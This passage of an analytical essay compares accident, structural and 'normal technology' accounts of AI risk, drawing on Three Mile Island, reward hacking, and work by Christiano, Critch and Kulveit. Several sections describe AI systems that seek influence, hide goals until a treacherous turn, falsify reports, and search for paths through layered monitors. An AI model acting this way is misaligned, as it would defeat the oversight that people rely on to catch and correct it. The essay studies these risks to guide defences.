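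Leveson's approach, system safety, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers state a constraint, such as "water must cover the core", then identify who or what enforces it, what commands that controller can give, and what feedback it receives. A controller acts on a model of the process, and when the model is wrong, a sensible command can be dangerous. The operators at Three Mile Island believed the valve was shut because they relied on a light that showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, not the valve's actual position. That belief and their training led them to cut the water.

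Leveson's method also applies to managers and regulators, since they set constraints and depend on feedback. This makes it more practical than Perrow's theory for someone running an existing plant. But an engineer hired to make the plant safer may never ask Perrow's question of whether it should exist.

### Had large pipe breaks drawn attention away from small leaks?

The Commission's answer was largely yes. It found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had focused mostly on large breaks in its licensing reviews and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, adds that the plant's safety analysis left out accidents that began with very small breaks. Nobody had told the valve's manufacturer that safety depended on the valve closing again.

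The Reactor Safety Study, a large government project of 1974, had already shown that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could lead to the same consequences. The Commission concluded from the study's figures that the industry should have expected an accident like this one within the roughly 400 reactor-years American plants had run. But the NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

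More specific warnings had also gone unheeded. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote that the same event at full power might well uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility spotted related dangers. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island as clear instructions.

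Commission member Thomas Pigford thought his colleagues had overstated the point. In *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, he points out that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident. He rejects the suggestion that an emphasis on large breaks left operators unprepared for the hydrogen from the damaged core. He argues that an analysis of any break, large or small, would have predicted the hydrogen if it had assumed that someone would turn the emergency water down so far. He faults the safety analyses for ignoring poor training, bad procedures and what operators might do if the valve stuck.

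The NRC's "single-failure criterion" was stricter about equipment than its name suggests. As Pigford explains, an applicant had to assume an initial fault, a loss of either internal or external power, and whichever additional component failure would make the accident worst. But these were all equipment failures, and the reviewers gave too little thought to operators who would switch off a working safety system because they misunderstood the situation. The NRC's focus on large breaks was therefore part of a wider habit of looking for danger in hardware.

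There is fairly good evidence that this habit affected decisions. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed eight investigations and found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant in view of its strategy for licensing and design. This is close to the mechanism critics of AI narratives have in mind, in which experts know about an ordinary failure but give it low priority because of how they picture the danger.

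Paying more attention to small breaks might still not have been enough. The American Nuclear Society notes that the plant behaved very differently with a stuck relief valve than in the small-break cases its analysis covered. An analyst who studied small leaks in pipes could have missed that the water level would be misleading. Someone had to trace the failure of this particular valve through to what an operator would see and do.

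### What one case can show

Three Mile Island shows that well-funded experts can neglect an ordinary failure while a different picture of danger dominates, even when they already have the relevant study. One accident can't show how often this happens. Perrow warns that investigators look for conditions at the site of an accident but rarely check sites that had the same conditions and no accident. Davis-Besse allows a partial check. It had the same regulator, manufacturer and valve failure, and its operators made a similar mistake, but it was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The regulator's focus on large breaks may explain why both plants were exposed, but not why only Three Mile Island lost its core.

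A single accident is also weak evidence about frequency. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, one accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 16,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island is not independent evidence for Perrow's theory either, because he developed the theory from it, as he recalls in *Normal Accidents*. The many ignored warnings even count somewhat against his reading, because an accident that several engineers had foreseen looks avoidable by the standard he applied to Chernobyl and Bhopal.

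The case also supports paying attention to small failures that could cause severe accidents, rather than to small failures in general. The regulators overlooked small leaks, which were likelier than large breaks and could also destroy the core. They did not neglect mild, frequent harms in favor of rare, severe ones. Their preparation for severe accidents also helped, because the containment building held almost all the radioactivity. Someone worried about losing control of an AI can accept all of this, and should then ask which misconfigurations and skipped checks could lead to that loss.

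### The accident model reaches AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made accidents a research subject in machine learning. It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. In its examples, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The second is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper also covered how to supervise a system when people can check only some of its behaviour, how to let a system try new actions safely, and how to keep it working well in conditions that differ from training.

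The paper's examples gave engineers something to test without any talk of superintelligence. In 2016 these examples were mostly thought experiments and results from games. Reward hacking has since become familiar in commercial systems, including the coding model described in the previous section. But the paper attributed accidents mainly to the objective and the training process, and said much less about the people who deploy a system or decide that it is ready.

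Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI systems are often opaque, connected to other systems and in competition with rivals, so errors can cascade before anyone detects them. Williams and Yampolskiy give an older example of how adding adaptation can create a new kind of failure. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, while an adaptive controller keeps estimating how its equipment behaves and adjusts itself to fit. During a long calm period, its data vary too little to keep those estimates accurate, so they drift. The system then oscillates violently, which supplies the missing information, and it settles down again. Engineers call this "bursting", and an operator who had only ever used thermostats would not understand what had happened.

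In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe criticised the machine-learning approach. After studying real incidents, they concluded that the 2016 vocabulary captures some of what goes wrong but needs a wider account of how people and institutions use a system. Dobbe later applied Leveson's work to AI and argued that nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone. The Uber crash fits their criticism, since testing the car's software alone would not have revealed the disabled emergency brake.

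*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a small slip got past people who were paying attention. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people rated worst. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the text close to ordinary language, and the model stayed fluent. Because the raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

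Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside extended this concern to catastrophes in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where organisational risk is one of four main categories. They argue that a developer could cause a disaster without malice or competitive pressure, through a weak safety culture or a leak of a dangerous model. The argument depends on how much damage a system could do. The OpenAI bug ruined one night of training, but the same bug could do far more harm in a system that controlled laboratories or weapons. No AI accident of that size has happened, so the likelihood of such a sequence is unknown.

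### What to work on

If the accident model is right, near misses are among the most valuable evidence available. Perrow cites a US government count, made after Bhopal, of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as bad. They didn't become catastrophes because other necessary conditions, such as the right wind or a nearby population, were absent. A regulator who counted only catastrophes would have learned nothing from these releases. AI developers could report when a monitor stopped a dangerous action, and how many similar runs went without trouble, so that others can tell which conditions matter.

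Two organisations investigated the Davis-Besse incident, and neither told other plants what to do. An AI reporting scheme therefore needs someone with the duty to turn reports into instructions and the power to check that developers follow them.

Safety culture is harder to assess. At Three Mile Island, a control room operator complained about the controls after an incident in April 1978, and the utility took no corrective action. Pigford doubted that an inquiry could examine attitudes directly and preferred to judge what organisations do. For an AI company, that suggests looking at how quickly managers act on internal warnings and whether a junior engineer has ever stopped a release, which would reveal much more than a statement of values.

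Redundancy means having a second safeguard in case the first fails, and how much it helps depends on whether the two fail independently. In a hypothetical example, two monitors each miss 1 dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a blind spot from the same training data, both miss it about 1 time in 900 (0.001 + 0.009²), or about 11 times as often. Developers face this problem when they use one AI model to monitor another from the same family. Perrow also warned that redundancy makes a system more complex and can cause the accidents it should prevent (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). A second monitor of a different kind is therefore more useful than several copies of the first.

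Slack and looser coupling give people time to notice a mistake. At Davis-Besse, someone closed the backup valve after 20 minutes, while at Three Mile Island it stayed open for over two hours. AI developers can add such time by delaying irreversible actions, releasing a model to a few users first, and limiting what one AI agent can trigger in another. They can also keep a human procedure working in case the model has to go offline. These measures slow AI products down. Perrow describes the same trade-off in nuclear power, where Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than the American designs but much less efficient.

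### Safeguards against a system that looks for gaps

Methods for preventing accidents usually assume that faults don't seek out weaknesses. Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up by chance. A misaligned AI could search for a path through the holes. If three independent safeguards each miss 1 random fault in 100, all three miss 1 in a million, but that figure doesn't apply to a system that can search for an action they all miss and then repeat it. Such a system might also falsify the reports that accident prevention depends on.

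A good incident record doesn't show that safeguards would withstand a capable opponent. This is a serious limit, and people who hold the single-optimiser picture are right to insist on it. Developers also need to attack their own safeguards, as security engineers do. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues tested a trained agent with disturbances chosen to make it fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed.

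Accident methods remain useful even so, because people have always worked around safeguards. The operators at Three Mile Island meant well when they overrode a working safety system. An engineer using Leveson's method can list the dangerous commands and remove the controller's power to give them, without deciding whether the cause would be confusion or malice. An open connection or ignored alarm that turns a minor fault into an accident would also help a hostile AI. The dispute over the testing incidents of 2026, which a later section covers, is partly about whether confusion or malice better describes them.

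### Whether "accident" excuses developers

Krueger objects that talk of accidents makes an obvious danger sound unforeseeable. He expects developers to deploy AI recklessly because they will gain from it while others bear much of the risk, and he says that a known side effect is not an accident. One commenter lends him some support by noting that many people in road safety now avoid the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame.

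Several engineers and safety researchers replied to Krueger that they use the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth associates industrial accidents with obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Steven Byrnes supports Shah's point about blame by citing the official inquiry into Three Mile Island, whose report assigned plenty of blame despite having "accident" in its title. Byrnes also finds the word useful for newcomers, who often assume a warning about AI is about somebody using it to kill people on purpose. Rob Bensinger doubts that "recklessness" would work better, since a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else.

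These replies defend the word "accident" fairly well, and Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to dividing all risks into accidents and misuse. His concern about incentives is harder to answer with accident theory. Perrow does name pressure to produce as a reason organisations fail to prevent avoidable accidents, but incident reporting doesn't stop careless developers from taking customers from careful ones. To prevent that, a regulator, court or insurer has to make careless developers pay.

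## Arguments that the danger lies in institutions and competition

Structural risk arises when reasonable choices and working systems add up to a result that nobody wanted, as when careful developers lose customers to careless ones. Whittlestone gives the example of fossil fuels. A coal-fired power station does what its engineers intended and its owners mean no harm, but the emissions from thousands of such stations change the climate.

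### Why two reasonable developers might both cut testing

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to finish safety testing before releasing a new model. The numbers here are invented and in millions of dollars. The market is worth 20, and the developers split it equally if they release at the same time. If only one cuts testing short, it releases sooner and takes 16, leaving 4 for its rival. Each developer that cuts testing short also adds a 5 percent chance of an accident that costs each of them 60, because customers turn against the whole industry. That lowers each developer's expected profit by 0.05 × 60 = 3.

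| | B finishes testing | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 1, B earns 13 |
| **A cuts testing** | A earns 13, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns 3 more by cutting testing, whatever B does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if B finishes testing, and 4 instead of 1 if B cuts it. B is in the same position, so both cut testing and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by finishing it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out any harm to the public.

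The trap depends on how much of the damage the developers bear. Cutting testing short gains a developer 6 in sales, so if an accident cost each company more than 120, both would finish testing without any outside pressure. The example is therefore harder to apply to extinction, in which the developers would lose everything. It would need a further assumption, perhaps that executives think the danger is small, or that each expects a rival to build the system anyway. Competition also doesn't always lower standards. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) mentions policy research showing that "races to the top" also have precedents and that industries differ.

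### Getting what people can measure

The developers in the table risk an accident that everyone would notice, but *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slower failure in which AI systems keep scoring well on the available measures. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works, but it can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

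Christiano expects machine learning to favour measurable goals over what people care about, because it makes trial and error far more powerful. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first it would do this by preventing crime, but eventually it might suppress complaints and hide its own failures. People would correct the measures for a while, but as the systems became more complex, they would have to hand over that job as well, to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Many people would be getting richer, and countries that slowed down would fall behind. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

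Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and adds a second story that ends "with a bang". Training may produce systems that seek influence, because scoring well in training is a good way to gain influence. These systems would be useful and harmless for as long as that served their goals. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together, leaving people unable to recover or to remove the systems that remained. Christiano also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, there might never be a medium-sized one that would provoke a stronger response.

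Both stories assume that developers fail at intent alignment, getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. So Christiano's account is only partly structural, and its second half comes close to the takeover that he calls a stereotype at the start. Readers have missed this. One commenter complained that a Vox article seemed to leave out the armed force that such systems would eventually control. Another worried that a vivid story about one risk would make readers think it was the main or only one.

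### Processes that don't depend on who runs them

Critch focuses more on the pressures that connect AI systems than on the systems themselves. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It also makes little difference who leads. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

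In his main story, the Production Web, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. They also sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a case against them under competition law based on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

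Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because companies are still under pressure to produce faster. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure. He regards both kinds of work as valuable and "arguably necessary".

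A good objection to this story is that a fully automated company could serve its shareholders faithfully while trading as efficiently as its rivals, and it would then have little reason to destroy the air its shareholders breathe. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from training, so his story relies on misalignment as well as competition. If the companies were aligned with their shareholders, the story would only work if the shareholders could not agree on limits to pollution. Climate change shows that this is possible, but it is a less convincing explanation of how everyone would die.

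Critch's shorter story about a "flash war" relies less on misalignment. Two countries each install a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything the country has. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. Better detectors would make a malfunction less likely, but a malfunction is fatal only because each country deters the other by threatening annihilation.

### When states and companies no longer need people

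*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the structural argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought to function. AI that replaces people weakens both, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

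In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to workers for over a century. Workers spend their wages on things they want, which gives companies a reason to produce them. If AI does most of the work, people no longer get that income from wages. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose to faster competitors. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

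States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on automated police would have less reason to listen to its citizens and less to fear from a protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its taxpayers. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway had democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterward. But Norway doesn't test the full argument, because it still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army.

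The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideologies that badly damage the communities that hold them have tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive while doing far more harm to people.

These systems may fail to correct one another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would come to depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. The AI companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying. Fixing the economy this way can therefore make keeping the state responsive to its people both more important and harder.

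Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the absolute form, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. The argument explains fairly well how people could lose bargaining power, but less well why a wealthy society would then let them starve, since supporting them might take only a small part of its output. However, Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

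### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh develops the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk into two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes the catastrophe through an abrupt event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

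| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing limited harm |
| Spread | Rapidly through most of society | Through particular sectors, whose problems then combine |
| Feedback | Each gain in the system's power makes the next one easier | Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next |
| Proposed governance | Central, international control of advanced AI | Separate monitors for each sector that share what they find |

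Several feedback loops drive the accumulative version. When governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. AI benefits people who already have the resources to adapt, which increases inequality and leaves those people better placed to benefit again. Automated traders react to one another's trades and amplify market swings. Military uses of AI affect rivalry between states, and that rivalry affects what AI they develop. Errors can also grow as one system's output becomes another's input.

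Kasirzadeh uses a scenario set in 2040 to illustrate how these loops could combine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, faked media have destroyed trust in public information, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one already unstable markets collapse, riots begin, and people who no longer believe official information can't coordinate a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

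A simple model shows why feedback matters more than the number of harms. Suppose a society has a hypothetical resilience score of 100, and every year AI-related disruptions remove 6 points and repairs restore 6. If a crisis lowers the score to 90 and repairs still restore 6 points a year, the score stays at 90. But if a weaker society also repairs itself less well, restoring only 6 percent of its current score each year, it regains 5.4 points in the next year and the score falls to 89.4. The gap from 100 then grows by 6 percent a year, and the score drops below 40 after about 31 years. An accumulative catastrophe therefore requires a decline in society's ability to repair damage as well as many ongoing harms.

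Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the world largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that such a crisis would be permanent.

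### Can one account cover present harms and extinction?

Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative hypothesis reconciles people focused on existential risk with people focused on AI's present harms, who often regard each other as rivals. She cites an interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that, unlike his own worries, the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's present harms, were not "existentially serious". If smaller harms can combine into a catastrophe, someone who works to limit surveillance or disinformation may also be reducing existential risk. Kasirzadeh therefore wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social risks compound as to how a superintelligence could fail.

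This makes the two kinds of work compatible, but they still compete for money and staff. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, so someone still has to decide which ones do. Linking a present harm to extinction could also make it seem important only as a step towards something worse, even though an automated system that wrongly accuses a family of fraud has wronged them whether or not society later collapses.

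*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which affected thousands of families, to show how an institution can end up pursuing a goal it never chose. Between 2013 and 2019, AI systems flagged "high-risk" benefit applicants and discriminated against certain groups. Chin and colleagues infer that the system was in effect selecting for features related to nationality and income, although it was meant to find fraud. The institution as a whole came to make the same errors.

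Most writers use "loss of control" to mean that people can't restrain an AI. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. On their definition, the Dutch authorities lost some control over whom they accused, although no AI gained power or resisted correction. This description is useful because asking whether anyone could switch the software off would have missed the problem. But the software only flagged applicants. Officials and the rules they followed turned those flags into accusations, so the case is also an ordinary failure of administration. The Dutch government's resignation over the scandal in 2021 shows that a democracy could still respond, though years too late for many of the families.

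In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) use "structural" in a different sense, arguing that language models learn blackmail and other coercion from records of how people behave when power is very unequal. Their larger worry, which is closer to Kasirzadeh's, is that AI speeds up decisions and so removes delays that have given badly designed institutions time to correct themselves.

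### What would count against the structural argument?

Structural accounts are hard to falsify because a supporter can treat either prosperity or decline as consistent with the argument. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and he notes that looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that AI systems would pursue. Kulveit and colleagues also say that economic growth could hide a loss of human influence.

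Some of the argument's predictions could fail. If AI took over most paid work and governments remained just as responsive to voters for the next twenty years, Kulveit and colleagues would have been wrong about something important. If they are right, companies that keep people in charge should also lose ground to those that don't. So far the evidence on this is mixed. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, used AI for two-thirds of its customer service chats in 2024 and reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Competition can evidently favour human workers where they do a better job and customers notice, but Klarna's reversal doesn't show what would happen once AI handled the difficult cases better too. People who see AI as a normal technology, a view covered in a later section, expect institutions to have more time for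 such corrections.

Nobody has specified the thresholds. Kasirzadeh sets their value aside as a separate subject, and Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among their open research questions. This gap is serious because, without a threshold or a way to measure resilience, a regulator can't tell a harmless decline from an emergency. In the resilience example, society collapses after about 12 years if the threshold is 80 points and about 31 years if it is 40. Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that her account is too complex to be useful, by saying that the complexity makes it more realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulation. That may be true, but a simulation would depend on any guesses researchers made about how strong the feedback is.

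Critics also ask why people with well-aligned AI would let any of this happen. A loyal AI could explain a complicated law to a voter, warn shareholders that their company was harming them, and help millions of people negotiate together. If that is right, researchers should work mainly on intent alignment, and people could then use aligned systems to solve the rest. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they maintain that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want.

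A perfectly loyal adviser would tell developer A to cut testing, because A earns more that way whatever developer B does. The adviser could help A escape this trap only by arranging a deal with B that both could verify and enforce. Aligned AI might make such deals much easier, which is the best reason to think the structural problem is solvable. But aligned AI would serve whoever controlled it, and people with no job and no shares might have little to offer in a negotiation. Even shareholders may lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

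### What to work on

People who accept the structural argument would start by changing the rules of competition. In the example, suppose a law made a developer that caused an accident repay its rival's loss of 60. Cutting testing would then cost the developer another 0.05 × 60 = 3 in expectation, exactly cancelling the advantage. If it also had to pay for harm to the public, finishing the tests would be the better choice. An enforced, shared testing standard could have the same effect. Such rules need to apply across borders, because in one version of the Production Web, companies move to countries with looser regulations and the stricter countries then relax theirs.

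Another priority is to keep power spread out. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs, so a fault at one of them could affect many customers at once. More suppliers would reduce that danger but might intensify the race between them, which is another reason for common safety rules. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively, limiting the assets AI systems can own and strengthening democratic processes. They expect limits on AI's influence to work only temporarily, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

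Institutions can also make mistakes easier to reverse. Chin and colleagues recommend giving an AI system more responsibility in small steps, and "demoting" it when it does worse than the people it replaced. This works only if the organisation keeps enough skilled staff to take the job back. Formal human approval isn't enough. In May 2026, on the anniversary of a massacre, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion that offended many people. An AI tool had reportedly helped to write the slogan. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments.

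Slow changes need monitoring because there may be no accident to investigate. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of economic output that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, the complexity of new laws, and how much popular culture people still create. A government could begin collecting these figures before anyone agreed on a threshold. Christiano's argument applies here too, since officials who have to meet a target for human involvement may find ways to improve the figure without giving people more influence.

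Some of these priorities conflict with those of the single-optimiser picture. An international body strong enough to stop any developer from building a superintelligence would itself hold great power. Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced systems with separate monitors for other sectors. Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state implies that the central body would also need to keep depending on people who could refuse its orders.

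## The argument that talk of superintelligence crowds out ordinary failures

People who work on runaway superintelligence compete for money, staff and public attention with people who work on the harm AI already does. Many critics think the first group gets too much of all three. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for example, wants to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects complaints like hers, most of them from the press, because few academics had set them out carefully.

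One complaint is that attention is limited. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion that month, as they seem to at least once a year, and that such language misdirects public concern.

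Other critics question the motives of the people who issue the warnings. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday stories attract investment, encourage countries to race to develop AI, and let a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. But a warning can be both self-serving and correct, as X and Sharma (2026) say in *The men building AI want us to fear it* about Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run AI companies and now back calls to slow AI down. Some well-known warnings also come from people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

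Critics also object that a small community sets the agenda. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how AI safety researchers sustain a shared culture through their own web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in 2023 that technologists alone should not decide which risks count. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to ideologies with roots in eugenics, and urged researchers to build testable systems for defined tasks. These criticisms are a reason to give less weight to agreement within the community, since people who read the same forums and apply to the same funders don't reach their views independently, though they don't show that the community is wrong about superintelligence.

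### The distraction claim as an argument

Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
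3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

Both premises are empirical, and Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first. They think ChatGPT explains both the rise in worry and the growth in funding for generative AI, which had increased nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives dominate policy discussions in other industries too, and those in tobacco and energy usually downplayed risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so talk of distant dangers evidently hadn't protected Google from criticism. California's governor signed bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

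The second premise depends on whether the supply of attention is fixed. Suppose a regulator has 10 inspectors, all working on present harms. Alarm about superintelligence leads to funding for 6 more, and the regulator assigns 4 of the 16 to extreme risks. That leaves 12 for present harms, 2 more than before. If the funding had covered only 2 more inspectors and the regulator had still assigned 4 to extreme risks, 8 would be left for present harms, 2 fewer than before.

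The same example shows a weakness in the evidence against distraction. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures in which interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased. But if the regulator would have had 14 inspectors on present harms without the alarm, ending up with 12 is still a loss, and growth figures can't rule that out. One of the paper's seven authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments. A later section covers an experiment that tests the distraction claim on individuals.

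Neither premise contains a value judgement, and the argument needs one to support a conclusion about what people should do. A hospital that postpones routine operations during an epidemic also diverts attention, and most people accept this if the epidemic is real. A critic who wants less talk of superintelligence has to add that attention would do more good if it went to present harms. That claim depends partly on a moral judgement about how to weigh people wronged through AI now against people it might kill later. It also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, so the distraction claim can't settle the dispute about superintelligence by itself.

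### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most influential account of why the catastrophe is unlikely. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, and Narayanan explained its argument again in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). They call a technology normal when people and institutions control how it spreads and its largest effects take decades, and they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

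Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so even if models improve suddenly, their effects may build gradually. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. People may also use AI less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

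Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. When they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex product, which the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly copy an existing diagnosis. A fault like this can kill patients even when the system has no misaligned goal.

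People who hold the single-optimiser picture focus on a system's goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the value of having a person approve every decision, because that person tends to start approving without checking. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of most jobs.

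They apply similar reasoning to misuse. A model can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows how it fits with the other steps in the plan. The main defences therefore belong downstream, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which also work against fraudsters who write their own emails.

On this view, a paperclip maximiser would be shut down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions, because its owner would already have seen it do something like steal paperclips when asked to get them quickly. This is a good answer to the fear of an over-literal machine, but a weaker answer to the treacherous turn, since a system that hid its goals would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception.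 But the essay offers no evidence that these methods would still work on a system more capable than its inspectors.

### Protection that creates other risks

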